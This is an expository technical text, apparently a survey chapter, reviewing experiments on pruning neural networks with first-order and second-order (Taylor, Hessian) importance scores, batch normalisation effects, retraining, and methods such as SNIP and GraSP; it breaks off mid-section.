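In their 2019 experiments, Molchanov and colleagues tried to predict the square of the removal cost, so a filter counts as important whether its removal raises or lowers the loss. To score a whole filter, they use the gate described earlier. Removing the filter moves its gate from 1 to 0. If g and h are the slope and curvature of the loss with respect to the gate, the Taylor expansion from earlier gives

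removal cost ≈ −g + ½h

The first-order score is g², the second-order score is (g − ½h)², and Optimal Brain Damage uses ½h alone. A filter may have hundreds of weights but only one gate, so the curvature is much easier to compute for gates than for individual weights.

The team compared these scores with the greedy oracle, their name for the greedy search described earlier, here based on the squared change in loss. They started with LeNet3, a small network with 73 per cent test accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Pruning by the first-order or second-order scores removed nearly as many units as the oracle before the loss reached a set limit, and Optimal Brain Damage performed similarly. Deleting the filters with the smallest weights was as bad as deleting filters at random.

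The next test used ResNet-18, a deeper network that reaches 94.79 per cent accuracy on the same photographs. Most of its layers are in blocks, each with two convolutions (layers of filters). The table gives Spearman's rank correlation between each score and the greedy oracle. In the first three columns of numbers, the gate comes after the batch normalisation layer that follows the first convolution in each block.

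| Score | First convolution in a block | Second convolution | All layers | All layers, gate before normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order | 0.968 | 0.849 | 0.957 | 0.286 |
| First-order | 0.955 | 0.811 | 0.924 | 0.295 |
| First-order, separate gradient for each image | 0.775 | 0.746 | 0.924 | 0.900 |
| Optimal Brain Damage | 0.855 | 0.707 | 0.901 | 0.299 |
| Weight magnitude | 0.660 | 0.677 | 0.861 | – |

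Every score is tested on the same network and against the same oracle. Adding curvature to the slope slightly improves the correlation with the oracle, while curvature alone gives a lower correlation than the slope alone. The comparison doesn't fully separate slope from curvature, because the first-order score squares each batch's gradient before averaging and so partly measures curvature in a converged network, as explained in the discussion of the Fisher information.

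The correlations over all layers also make the weaker scores look better than they are. Magnitude reaches 0.861 overall but only 0.66 to 0.68 within the blocks. Some layers matter more than others, so a score can get a high overall correlation largely by ranking the layers correctly. The correlations for single layers are more relevant for choosing between two filters in the same layer.

### Why the position of the gate matters

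Moving the gate to the other side of the normalisation layer reduces the overall correlation of the first-order score from 0.924 to 0.295. Molchanov and colleagues conclude that normalisation strongly affects scores computed at the gate.

During training, a batch normalisation layer subtracts a feature map's mean over the batch, divides by its standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. If a gate in front of this layer falls from 1 to 0.5, the map's values, mean and standard deviation all halve, so the normalised output stays the same. The loss is therefore flat for every positive value of the gate. The slope and curvature at 1 are both close to zero, and neither can predict the effect of setting the gate to 0, which removes the signal. This would explain why the second-order score fails as badly as the first-order one.

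It would also explain why separate gradients for each image still give a correlation of 0.900. Halving the map for a single image changes that image's normalised value, because the other images in the batch keep their old values. These effects cancel when summed over the batch, but their squares do not. The correlation for the second convolution in each block is the same in both experiments because its gate did not move.

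A gate after the normalisation layer avoids this problem, because setting it to zero removes the learned scale and shift along with the map, and the slope at the gate depends on both. Molchanov and colleagues put their gates there for their main results.

### A score that correlates well but prunes badly

Molchanov and colleagues found that the Optimal Brain Damage score had a correlation of 0.901 with the oracle on ResNet-18 but performed poorly when they used it to prune the network without retraining. The results differ because they squared the score for the correlation, to match the oracle's squared loss changes, but kept its sign for pruning, as the original method prescribes.

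Suppose three filters have curvature scores of −0.4, 0.1 and 0.2. Squaring the scores gives 0.16, 0.01 and 0.04, so the filter with negative curvature ranks as the most important. If the signs are kept, that filter has the lowest score and is removed first.

The diagonal of the Hessian has negative entries in deep networks, and Molchanov and colleagues report that deleting the corresponding filters made the network less stable. This agrees with their 2016 finding about absolute and signed changes in loss. The result is therefore evidence against the signed score, but not against curvature in general. The Gauss-Newton approximation would avoid the negative entries.

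### Larger networks on ImageNet

Molchanov and colleagues then used ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. They could test only the first-order score there, because the Hessian computation did not fit in memory. They set each filter to zero in turn and measured the change in loss on a few thousand images. In the table, the first number in each cell is Spearman's correlation over all layers, and the second is the average of the correlations within each layer.

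| Score | ResNet-101 | VGG11 | DenseNet-201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order, gate after normalisation | 0.965 / 0.870 | 0.999 / 0.974 | 0.932 / 0.849 |
| First-order, summed over filter weights | 0.874 / 0.740 | 0.983 / 0.627 | 0.817 / 0.836 |
| First-order on layer outputs (2016 method) | 0.287 / 0.586 | 0.968 / 0.581 | 0.472 / 0.699 |
| Weight magnitude | 0.587 / 0.651 | 0.812 / 0.603 | 0.300 / 0.737 |

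The gated score is the best throughout, and magnitude ranks filters poorly across layers. An overall correlation can be misleading. On VGG11, summing the first-order score over filter weights gives a correlation of 0.983 over all layers but only 0.627 within them. The 2016 method does well on VGG11 but badly on the other two networks, which have skip connections that carry signals past some of the layers.

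The measured effect of removal varies with the images used. The original measurements, made on training images, had a correlation of 0.957 with repeat measurements on test images. A score is unlikely to agree with either set much better than the two sets agree with each other.

The gated score also had a Pearson correlation above 0.92 with the measured importance over all layers of ResNet-101 and DenseNet-201. This supports using the score to rank filters, but not to predict how much the loss will change. Molchanov and colleagues conclude that they can predict this change almost exactly for every filter, but the Pearson correlation would be the same if every prediction were ten times too large. It also gives a lot of weight to the few filters with the largest squared changes.

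These figures are for filters removed one at a time. They do not show whether using curvature would have helped on networks of this size, or how well the scores work when thousands of filters are removed together.

### Pruning in small steps

On ResNet-18, Molchanov and colleagues compared scores computed once at the start with scores recomputed after every 100 deleted filters. The fixed scores performed clearly worse. A fixed version of the oracle also did worse, so even exact measurements of the effect of removal become outdated as a network is pruned.

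On ImageNet, the team removed 10,000 filters from ResNet-101, either all at once or in small groups with new scores each time. After retraining, the network pruned all at once had an error of 25.3 per cent, 0.68 percentage points higher than the one pruned gradually. Because both networks were retrained, this gap may be larger or smaller than the gap immediately after removal, by an unknown amount.

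Laurent and colleagues studied the size of the steps more closely, removing individual weights without retraining between rounds. They used a small network with about 260,000 weights for MNIST handwritten digits, and VGG11 and ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. They removed 98.85 per cent of the weights in the digit network and 95.6 per cent in the other two.

Using more rounds of deletion greatly improved the results for every score that used slope or curvature. Magnitude doesn't benefit, because deleting some weights leaves the size of the others unchanged. With a single round and no penalty on deleting large weights, Optimal Brain Damage failed in all five repetitions on at least one of the networks, with losses too large to plot.

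How the deletions are divided between rounds also matters. Suppose we want to reach 95.6 per cent sparsity in 14 rounds. A linear schedule removes the same number of weights in each round, about 6.8 per cent of the original total. Only 11.2 per cent of the weights are left before the last round, so that round removes about 61 per cent of them. An exponential schedule removes a fixed share of the remaining weights in each round, here about 20 per cent.

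Laurent and colleagues measured how far each round of pruning moved the weights. The exponential schedule kept this distance more even across rounds and gave a smaller final change in loss. The linear schedule needed roughly ten times as many rounds to do as well. With 140 rounds on VGG11, the difference between the schedules disappeared, because even the linear schedule's largest step was then small.

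### Slope and curvature at high sparsity

Laurent and colleagues used 140 rounds, which let them compare the scores under conditions that suit the Taylor expansion. They computed each score on 1,000 training examples per round, and using the whole training set made no difference. The table shows the mean absolute change in loss over five repetitions, before any retraining.

| Network | Magnitude | Curvature only | Slope only | Slope and curvature |
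|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit network | 2.02 | 1.83 | 1.17 | 1.05 |
| VGG11 | 1.84 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| ResNet-18 | 2.23 | 1.95 | 1.36 | 1.22 |

A classifier that gives each of ten classes the same probability has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30, so magnitude pruning brought the digit network and ResNet-18 close to guessing. With its best settings, magnitude pruning raised the digit network's error by 72 percentage points, while pruning by slope raised it by 16 and pruning by the combined score raised it by 15.

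On the digit network, the change in loss was 1.83 with the curvature score, 1.17 with the slope, and 1.05 with the two combined. The slope contributed more than the curvature because pruning without retraining moves the network away from its minimum. On VGG11, the differences between the three scores were within the variation between repetitions. On ResNet-18, the combined score had the lowest average change in loss, but its lead over the slope was also smaller than that variation.

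The "slope only" score may in effect include some curvature. For each score, Laurent and colleagues chose the best strength λ for the penalty on large weights described earlier, ½λw². Adding this penalty to the first-order score resembles assuming the same curvature λ for every weight, so the experiment partly compares measured curvatures with a single assumed one. It supports their conclusion that measured diagonal curvature adds little to a well-tuned first-order score, but it doesn't show that the gradient is enough by itself.

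The design isolates the effect of choosing which weights to remove, because the surviving weights keep their trained values. It doesn't test whether the scores rank individual weights correctly by the effect of removing them, because each run gives only the combined effect of all its deletions. A lower loss at this stage is also a poor guide to accuracy after retraining, which the next section covers.

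### When the second-order term makes a large difference

A more recent comparison, in *FAIR-Pruner* (Lin, Hussien and colleagues, 2025), found a much larger benefit from curvature. The paper describes a method that ranks the channels of each layer (the parts that each produce one feature map) in two ways. The first ranking is used to propose deleting channels that respond similarly to images of different classes. The second is based on the estimated change in loss from deleting each channel, and is used to protect channels with large estimates.

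For each possible number of deletions m, the method takes the m channels most suited to deletion and the m channels most in need of protection, and counts how many are in both groups. It then deletes as many channels from the layer as it can while keeping this overlap, as a share of m, within a set tolerance.

Lin and colleagues compared first-order and second-order estimates of the loss on one version of the classifier VGG16, which had an accuracy of 92.26 per cent on CIFAR-10. They kept the trained network, the deletion ranking and the tolerance fixed, and changed only the estimate. In the deepest convolutional layer, they also used each estimate directly to rank channels for deletion. Removing 20 per cent of the channels lowered accuracy by 0.30 percentage points with the first-order estimate and by 0.20 with the second-order estimate. When 10 per cent were removed, about 88 per cent of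 the chosen channels were the same under both estimates.

The differences were far larger when the method pruned all the convolutional layers together.

| Tolerance | Parameters removed, first / second order (%) | Accuracy lost, first order (points) | Accuracy lost, second order (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.4 / 8.6 | 64.2 | 24.9 |
| 0.05 | 12.6 / 12.6 | 68.9 | 27.7 |
| 0.10 | 23.4 / 22.6 | 75.7 | 43.3 |
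| 0.15 | 30.4 / 29.8 | 80.6 | 80.4 |
| 0.20 | 38.2 / 37.6 | 82.3 | 82.1 |

At zero tolerance, pruning with the second-order estimate left accuracy almost 40 points higher while removing slightly more parameters. At a tolerance of 0.15 or more, both networks were close to the 10 per cent accuracy expected from guessing, so the test could no longer show which estimate was better. At a tolerance of 0.10, three passes through the training data largely removed the difference in accuracy, and the networks finished at 87.60 and 87.64 per cent.

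In the all-layer test, the estimate of the loss only limits how many channels can be deleted from each layer, while the other ranking determines the order of deletion. A better estimate may have helped mainly by changing how the deletions were distributed among the layers, which would explain why it helped so little within a single layer.

The form of the first-order estimate may also have put it at a disadvantage. Lin and colleagues add up gradient times weight over all the parameters of a channel, average over the images and only then take the absolute value. Positive and negative effects can cancel in both the sum and the average, a problem Molchanov and colleagues found with such sums for large groups of weights. The experiment therefore shows that curvature can correct this first-order estimate on one network. A first-order score that squares before averaging might have needed less correction.

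### Adding interactions between layers

All the curvature scores in these comparisons ignore the interactions between weights. Sun, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Brain Apoptosis*, try to include them. For weight i, they want to compute

w_i × (sum over j of H_ij w_j)

where H_ij is the Hessian entry for weights i and j. Using the whole row of the Hessian in this way amounts to scoring each weight as if all the others were about to be deleted too. In the earlier network that adds u and v, with both weights at 1, each weight would score 2 + 2 = 4. Half the sum of the two scores is 4, which is the cost of deleting both. The cost of deleting just one is 1. Such a score is therefore better suited to predicting heavy pruning than single removals.

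Sun and colleagues nevertheless tested it on single removals. They masked one neuron at a time in the first convolutional layer and the three following blocks of ResNet-32, and measured the change in loss. The table first gives Spearman's correlation averaged within layers, then its range over four options for rescaling the scores before combining the layers, including no rescaling.

| Score | CIFAR-100, within layers | CIFAR-100, combined | CIFAR-10, within layers | CIFAR-10, combined |
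|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal Brain Apoptosis | 0.443 | 0.444 to 0.500 | 0.421 | 0.379 to 0.456 |
| First-order | 0.292 | −0.157 to 0.457 | 0.409 | 0.080 to 0.444 |
| Optimal Brain Damage | 0.287 | 0.222 to 0.541 | 0.347 | 0.186 to 0.426 |
| Optimal Brain Surgeon | 0.304 | 0.222 to 0.407 | 0.362 | 0.166 to 0.373 |
| Weight magnitude | 0.271 | −0.247 to 0.433 | 0.289 | −0.187 to 0.443 |

CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The new score has the highest correlation within layers on both datasets, though the first-order score does almost as well on CIFAR-10. The new score's main advantage is that rescaling affects it less. For the older scores, the choice of rescaling often matters more than the choice of score, and Optimal Brain Damage has the highest figure in the table.

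All these correlations are far below the 0.9 that Molchanov and colleagues reported for several scores on ResNet-18. The studies used different networks, layers and ways of scoring a whole unit, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, they show that first-order and second-order scores don't always correlate above 0.9 with the measured effect of removal.

It is doubtful that the better results come from a more complete Hessian. Sun and colleagues describe their calculation as free of approximation, but their derivation leaves out part of each interaction. Suppose a network multiplies an input of 1 by u in one layer and by v in the next. The target is t and the loss is half the squared error. The slope along v is (uv − t)u. Changing u changes both factors of this product, so the interaction is

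(uv − t) + uv

The paper's derivation treats uv − t, the slope of the loss at the later layer's output, as constant, so the interaction it gives is just uv − t. At u = v = t = 1, this formula gives 0, but the true interaction is 1.

The missing term is the Gauss-Newton part, which is the larger part when a network fits its data well. Multiplying the remaining term by both weights gives (uv − t)uv, which is also the gradient times the weight for either u or v. The supposed interaction score in this small network is therefore the first-order score with its sign kept. Skip connections, normalisation and additive constants make real networks more complicated, but the example shows that an improvement over other scores need not come from measuring interactions more accurately.

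Sun and colleagues also pruned individual weights from ResNet-20, an image classifier with 91 per cent accuracy. With 10 per cent of the weights removed, accuracy fell to 11 per cent using their first-order baseline and 10 per cent using Optimal Brain Damage, but was 90.7 per cent using magnitude and 90.8 per cent using their new score. With 90 per cent removed, accuracy was 67 per cent using magnitude and 86.3 per cent using the new score.

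The two baselines collapsed early, which is hard to reconcile with the results of Laurent and colleagues, whose versions of the same scores matched or beat magnitude at far higher sparsity. Sun and colleagues added weight magnitude to their own score because they had noticed that some weights had zero gradients. If the baselines lacked this correction, they may have deleted large weights whose measured gradients were zero. Comparing the new score with magnitude is more informative than comparing it with these baselines, although the new score also includes magnitude.

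### How much of the benefit comes from selection

Methods based on Optimal Brain Surgeon choose which weights to delete and also adjust the weights that remain, so higher accuracy after pruning could come from either step. Saikumar and Varghese (2025), in *Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning*, separated the effects of the two steps using MobileNet, a small image classifier trained on ImageNet.

WoodFisher, the Combinatorial Brain Surgeon and CHITA, a faster method, all use curvature to choose which weights to remove and to adjust the rest. In tests on one network with the adjustments switched off, all three gained at most about two percentage points over selection by magnitude. With the adjustments switched on, they gained much more. Choosing weights by magnitude and then applying the same kind of adjustment worked about as well as the complete methods, so nearly all the advantage on this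 network came from adjusting the surviving weights.

Saikumar and Varghese also compared the weights that magnitude and CHITA selected. The two selections differed for only 0.0095 per cent of MobileNet's weights, or fewer than 500 in a network of under five million, so it is unsurprising that they performed alike. But if curvature differs widely between weights, ½hw² and w² should not give almost the same selection. The constant that such methods add to the Hessian may explain the overlap, since a large constant pushes the ranking towards magnitude. If so, the finding may reflect how these methods work in practice more than what accurate curvature could contribute.

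The study also found a source of damage that has little to do with which weights are important. Deleting weights usually makes the signals in a network vary less from one input to another. A batch normalisation layer in a trained network rescales its input using the mean and variance recorded during training. After pruning, these values are out of date, and the layer divides a weaker signal by the old, larger standard deviation. The loss of variation builds up through the network, so if each of 25 layers keeps 90 per cent of the variance, only about 7 per cent is left at the end. Saikumar and Varghese call this signal collapse. In a ResNet-20 at 90 per cent sparsity, it caused the network to put more than 99.4 per cent of test images in the same class.

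The remedy, REFLOW, passes 6,400 training images through the pruned network and records the means and variances again, without changing any trained weights. The table gives MobileNet's accuracy after pruning, which was 71.96 per cent before.

| Sparsity | Magnitude | WoodFisher | Combinatorial Brain Surgeon | CHITA | Magnitude with REFLOW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62.61 | 68.91 | 70.21 | 70.42 | 70.48 |
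| 60% | 41.94 | 60.90 | 66.37 | 67.30 | 67.83 |
| 70% | 6.78 | 29.36 | 55.11 | 59.40 | 61.54 |
| 80% | 0.11 | 0.24 | 16.38 | 29.78 | 43.37 |

At 80 per cent sparsity, new records raised the accuracy of the magnitude-pruned network from 0.11 to 43.37 per cent. They raised the accuracy of ResNeXt-101, which has over 45 million parameters, from under 4.1 to 78.9 per cent. The comparison in the table somewhat favours REFLOW, because the curvature methods were tested without new records. When Saikumar and Varghese used new records with magnitude pruning, CHITA's selection alone and the full CHITA method on ResNet-20, all three reached similar accuracy.

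Accuracy straight after pruning is therefore a poor measure of how well a method selects weights in networks with batch normalisation, unless the experiment also updates the stored means and variances. This may account for some of the differences between studies. In Saikumar and Varghese's experiment, ResNet-20 had 54 per cent accuracy after magnitude pruning at 80 per cent sparsity, and 78.5 per cent when the stored means and variances were updated. Sun and colleagues report 85 per cent for the same network design and dataset, so their procedure must have differed in more than the choice of weights.

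Signal collapse from outdated batch normalisation statistics can't explain every advantage over magnitude, however. Laurent and colleagues used a VGG11 without batch normalisation and didn't adjust the surviving weights before measuring the loss, so the difference on that network between 1.84 for magnitude and 0.86 for slope and curvature came entirely from deleting different weights.

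## Experiments that retrain the network after removal

Engineers usually retrain an image network after pruning it, so they care more about the error after retraining than the loss right after removal. If retraining reverses most of the increase in loss caused by removal, as it did in the earlier network that adds u and v, a score that estimates this increase more accurately may not lead to a better final network.

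### Error after retraining

Laurent and colleagues retrained the networks from their pruning experiments, using the original training settings and number of epochs (passes through the training data). Pruning by magnitude had raised ResNet-18's error by 74 percentage points, and pruning by slope and curvature combined had raised it by 21. After retraining, the error was 0.2 points above the original network's in both cases. The table gives the increase in error on held-out images after retraining, in percentage points. A negative figure means the pruned network made fewer mistakes than the original.

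| Network | Magnitude | Curvature only | Slope only | Slope and curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit network | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| VGG11 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

On VGG11, slope still beat magnitude by half a point. Part of that lead may come from tuning, because the table gives each score's best result over many penalty strengths and numbers of pruning rounds, and neither setting changes a ranking by magnitude.

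Across all runs, Spearman's correlation between the change in loss after removal and the final increase in error was 0.67 for the digit network, 0.27 for VGG11 and 0.20 for ResNet-18. The settings that best preserved the loss did not give the lowest final error. After one epoch of retraining, removing parameters by slope or curvature no longer gave a lower training loss than removing them by magnitude on VGG11 and ResNet-18. Laurent and colleagues also tried nine combinations of learning rate and weight decay for the retraining. Tuning these improved the final networks but did not raise the correlation.

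The correlations are low partly because the different scores lead to similar final errors. On ResNet-18, these errors differ by about 0.1 points between scores and by about 0.2 points between repetitions with the same score. Even a perfect measure of how good a selection is would correlate only weakly with such noisy results.

Even with these correlations, the choice of which parameters to remove still matters. After retraining, the digit network had an error of 47 per cent with random pruning, compared with about 4 per cent with magnitude pruning. VGG11 and ResNet-18 stayed at chance accuracy when retrained after random pruning.

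The digit network kept only about 3,000 of its 260,000 weights, while VGG11 kept more than 400,000, which may be why the initial damage still mattered in the digit network. When Laurent and colleagues pruned VGG11 to 89.3 per cent sparsity, retraining restored its original performance. At 98.6 per cent, it performed no better than chance after retraining, whichever score they used. The choice of score can therefore only affect VGG11's final performance somewhere between these two levels.

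### Choosing filters by their true removal cost

If the scores in these tests were too inaccurate, a better estimate might still help. Feng and colleagues ruled this out by measuring the loss directly instead of estimating it. They deleted a set of filters, measured the loss, retrained the network, and repeated this for many other sets. They use "oracle pruning" to mean choosing the set with the lowest loss before retraining. Molchanov and colleagues' oracle removes one filter at a time, whereas this one removes the whole set together, so its measurement includes every interaction among the removed filters.

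The smallest network, LeNet5-Mini, classifies digits and has ten filters in each layer. There are only 252 ways to remove five filters from one layer, so the team could try them all. The table gives Kendall's correlation between the loss after removal and the test accuracy after retraining. For a useful criterion, the correlation is negative, because a lower loss should lead to a higher accuracy.

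| Share of one layer's filters removed | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.60 | −0.76 | −0.71 |
| 50% | −0.51 | −0.51 | −0.60 |
| 70% | −0.19 | −0.44 | −0.19 |
| 80% | 0.24 | −0.44 | −0.09 |

When only a few filters are removed, the resulting damage predicts the final accuracy quite well. The relation weakens as more filters are removed and when the removals are spread over several layers. With half the filters removed from two layers, the correlation was between −0.01 and −0.26, depending on the pair of layers, and with half removed from all three it was −0.14.

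For larger networks, Feng and colleagues drew random sets containing half the filters of each pruned layer. The correlations between loss after removal and performance after retraining were 0.02 for ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, 0.01 for VGG19 on CIFAR-100 and 0.19 for ResNet-18 on ImageNet. All three are below their minimum of 0.2, and all are positive, whereas a useful correlation would be negative. Of two pruned versions of ResNet-56, the one with the lower loss after removal performs better after retraining only about half the time.

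They also report an "anomaly ratio", the share of sets that finished with better accuracy than the set with the lowest loss. It was 25 per cent for ResNet-56, 37 per cent for ResNet-18 and 71 per cent for VGG19. This ratio depends on how one network turned out, the one from the lowest-loss set. If loss and final accuracy were unrelated, the ratio would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent, so a single value of 25 or 71 per cent is weak evidence either way. The correlations are more reliable because they use every pair of networks.

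Retraining the largest models took too much compute for more than a handful of runs. For these models, Feng and colleagues counted counterexamples, which are pairs of pruned networks where the one with the lower loss had the lower accuracy after retraining. They pruned ViT-B/16, a transformer that classifies images, in ten ways, and 26 of the 45 pairs were counterexamples. That share, 58 per cent, is equivalent to a Kendall correlation of 0.16 between loss and accuracy.

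The team also tested four pruning methods on TinyLLaVA-3.1B, a model that answers questions about images. The losses after removal were 1.35, 1.24, 1.17 and 1.16. After retraining, the average scores on five benchmarks were 61.4, 61.4, 61.0 and 61.0. (The paper reports averages of 76 to 77 because it divides the sum of the five scores by four.) The two versions with the higher losses scored higher after retraining, but by less than 0.4 points, and the team retrained each version only once.

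Optimal Brain Damage, the first-order score and their relatives all estimate how much the loss changes when parameters are removed. If the true change barely predicts accuracy after retraining, then a better estimate of it, whether from the gradient or the curvature, can't improve the final network much. A score might still help if it measured something else, such as how easily the remaining weights can learn. Feng and colleagues also accept that estimates of the change in loss remain useful when no retraining follows, and give the pruning of language models as an example.

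Feng and colleagues also applied the same analysis to two scores instead of the measured loss, using ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. The correlation with final accuracy was −0.006 for the total magnitude of the removed filters and 0.046 for their total first-order score. They read the signs as consistent with magnitude pruning and inconsistent with first-order pruning. But neither correlation is distinguishable from zero, so the test gives no reason to prefer either score.

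Pruning in several rounds did not restore the relation. The team removed 10 per cent of ResNet-50's parameters at a time, with 15 epochs of retraining after each of the first four rounds and 60 after the last. They compared the loss after each round with the final test loss, for two learning-rate schedules. The correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.10, and none was significantly positive.

### Why the relation breaks down

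Feng and colleagues attribute the breakdown to harder tasks and larger networks. To test this, they removed half the filters from LeNet5-Mini's first layer. The correlation was weaker when the network classified clothing or handwritten Japanese characters instead of digits. It also weakened when they added layers to the network or filters to the pruned layer.

Extra filters and layers give a network more ways to compensate for a deletion, which fits the difference between Laurent and colleagues' digit network and their larger ones. But spare capacity can't be the whole explanation, because removing more filters from LeNet5-Mini leaves it with less capacity, yet the correlation became weaker.

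Heavy damage may be another cause. The losses of the ten pruned versions of ViT-B/16 ranged from 6.98 to 7.07 before retraining. Assigning equal probability to each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes gives a loss of 6.91, so every version did slightly worse than this. Small differences in loss between such badly damaged networks probably contain little information about how much each one can relearn. After retraining, their accuracies were between 74.1 and 76.3 per cent.

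Experiments on random sets of filters also test only a narrow range of what a score can do. Suppose a network has 1,000 filters, and removing each one raises the loss by an amount between 0 and 1. Suppose also that these amounts are spread evenly over that range and simply add up. Removing a random half then raises the loss by about 250, and among 1,000 random halves nearly all will raise it by between 235 and 265. Removing the 500 filters that matter least raises it by only 125. A study of random halves would never include a set like that. It might find no correlation between the rise in loss and the quality of the retrained network within the range of 235 to 265, even if a rise of only 125 led to a much better network.

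The results on random sets therefore apply most directly to choosing between selections of similar quality, and are weaker evidence about whether a careful selection beats a random one. Most of the experiments also removed half of every layer, so those experiments don't test whether a score is good at deciding how much to remove from each layer.

Accuracy after a short period of retraining predicted final accuracy much better than the loss after removal did. Feng and colleagues retrained pruned networks for a tenth of the usual time, shortening the learning-rate schedule to match, and found that accuracy at that point was highly correlated with accuracy after full retraining. This method could help to choose between a few candidate networks, but it takes far too long to score individual weights.

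### Gradient and curvature scores on a retrained network

Navarrete, Cuadrado Ávila and colleagues (2025), in *What Scalable Second-Order Information Knows for Pruning at Initialization*, tested whether selecting weights by score helps when the network is retrained afterwards. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to an accuracy of 93.73 per cent, removed individual weights in a single step, and retrained the network. The table gives the accuracy after retraining, in per cent, averaged over three runs. The curvature comes from Hutchinson's estimate of the Hessian diagonal, except in the last row.

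| Score | 80% sparsity | 95% | 98% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 91.07 | 87.53 | 84.45 | 81.01 |
| Magnitude | 93.55 | 92.29 | 90.91 | 89.30 |
| Gradient alone | 93.60 | 92.36 | 90.46 | 88.70 |
| First-order | 93.55 | 92.56 | 90.84 | 89.01 |
| Curvature alone | 93.43 | 92.13 | 90.16 | 88.69 |
| Curvature times squared weight | 93.72 | 92.70 | 91.41 | 89.52 |
| Empirical Fisher times squared weight | 93.67 | 92.50 | 91.16 | 89.10 |

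Every score gives far better results than random selection at high sparsity, so the choice of which weights to remove affects the final network. The differences among the scores are small. At 80 per cent sparsity, their results are within 0.3 points of one another, which is comparable to the variation between runs.

At 98 per cent sparsity, the diagonal curvature score leads magnitude by 0.5 points and the first-order score by 0.6, and its lead over magnitude is larger than the variation between runs. At 99 per cent, the runs vary too much to separate the best scores. Including the weight itself in the score usually helps. From 95 per cent sparsity upwards, multiplying the curvature by the squared weight adds 0.6 to 1.3 points, and multiplying the gradient by the weight adds 0.2 to 0.4. The Taylor expansion predicts this benefit, so the increase in loss from removing weights still seems to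 matter somewhat after retraining when very few weights remain. However, these results come from one network trained on one dataset.

### SNIP and GraSP

Some methods prune a network before training or soon after it starts, which saves the computation of training the full network. The loss is then far from its minimum, so its slope is large. The starting weights are usually small, so removing one is a small step. The earlier formula for the slope term's range suggests that both conditions favour the gradient as a measure of which weights matter.

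SNIP, by Lee, Ajanthan and Torr, gives each weight of an untrained network a gate like Mozer and Smolensky's and scores the weight by the magnitude of the loss's derivative with respect to that gate. This is the first-order score, applied before training.

GraSP, by Wang, Zhang and Grosse, uses the gradient norm in an unusual way. It doesn't treat a large gradient as a sign that a weight matters. Instead, it removes the weights whose removal should make the gradient norm of the whole network larger, on the idea that a steeper slope will let the pruned network learn faster. If the weights move by a small step s, the gradient g becomes about g + Hs. Setting one weight w to zero therefore changes the squared gradient norm by about

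−2w × (Hg)

where (Hg) is that weight's entry in the Hessian-vector product. GraSP uses w × (Hg) as its score and deletes the weights with the lowest values, which are often negative.

Lubana and Dick (2020), in *A Gradient Flow Framework for Analyzing Network Pruning*, connect these scores to weight magnitude. They consider gradient flow, an idealised form of training in which the weights move downhill continuously. Each weight then changes at the rate −g, and the gradient changes at the rate −Hg. For a single weight, it follows that

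rate of change of w² = −2gw

rate of change of that rate = 2(g² + w × (Hg))

Apart from constants and the g² term, magnitude measures a weight's squared size, the first-order score measures how fast that squared size is changing, and GraSP measures how fast that change is speeding up or slowing down. A low first-order score means that the weight's size is barely changing, which reflects the progress of training and doesn't imply that the weight is useless.

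The one-weight network with loss 1.5(w − 2)² provides a check. At w = 3, the gradient and the curvature are both 3, so w² is changing at a rate of −18, and that rate is changing at a rate of 2 × (9 + 27) = 72. Solving for w as a function of time gives the same numbers.

In the same example, GraSP's formula predicts that removing the weight will lower the squared gradient norm by 54. The squared norm starts at 9 and can't be negative, so that drop is impossible, and removing the weight raises it to 36. At w = 2, where training would end, g is zero and so is the GraSP score. GraSP, like the plain gradient, therefore can't rank weights at a minimum, even though it uses the Hessian.

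### Pruning in the first epochs

Lubana and Dick tested the scores on three image networks, removing 50 to 75 per cent of the filters. They pruned in rounds, training for one epoch before removing some filters each time, and continued training after the last round. With more rounds, the later deletions came from networks that were already partly trained. The table gives the final accuracy of ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 with 60 per cent of its filters removed. The unpruned network's accuracy was 93.1 per cent.

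| Score | 1 round | 5 rounds | 25 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 91.41 | 91.80 | 91.95 |
| First-order | 91.09 | 91.39 | 91.47 |
| GraSP | 90.81 | 80.15 | 10.00 |
| GraSP, softened predictions | 91.01 | 90.44 | 86.23 |
| Absolute value of GraSP | 91.21 | 91.25 | 91.63 |

GraSP worked after a single epoch, but when the pruning took 25 rounds, the network did no better than guessing. Lubana and Dick found that the GraSP score was highly correlated with gradient times weight throughout training. This makes sense if the curvature is positive, because the score for a single weight is that product multiplied by the curvature, so the score and the product have the same sign. GraSP first deletes the weights with the most negative scores, which are the ones whose removal raises the loss most according to the gradient. In these tests it removed many weights from the early layers, which permanently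 damaged the network.

Dividing the network's logits by 200 before computing the gradient, as originally suggested for GraSP, makes the predictions much less confident. This reduced the damage but did not prevent it. Taking the absolute value of each weight's GraSP score worked much better, because it protects weights whose removal would greatly increase or decrease the gradient norm.

Magnitude beat the first-order score in 17 of the 18 comparisons across networks, datasets and numbers of rounds, by up to 1.4 points. Lubana and Dick explain this with a bound from gradient flow. The total squared distance the weights have moved by time T is at most T times the fall in the loss. They argue that large weights have contributed most to learning, since weights start small. But the bound only limits the total movement and doesn't establish which weights lowered the loss.

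They also proposed a new score, which multiplies each weight's first-order score by its magnitude and sums the results over a filter. It beat the plain first-order score in all 18 comparisons. Some of that gain may come simply from the new score adding only positive numbers. Their version of the first-order score keeps the signs when it sums over a filter's weights, which allows the cancellation described earlier.

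### When the Hessian doesn't change the ranking

The absolute version of GraSP finished within 0.2 points of the first-order score in every column of the table, although it requires a Hessian-vector product. Pham, Ta and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Pruning at Initialisation through the lens of Graphon Limit*, derive a case in which the two rank weights alike. They study an untrained network with one very wide hidden layer, squared error and a single training example. SNIP's score for a first-layer weight is then proportional to

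size of the input × influence of the hidden unit on the output × size of the weight

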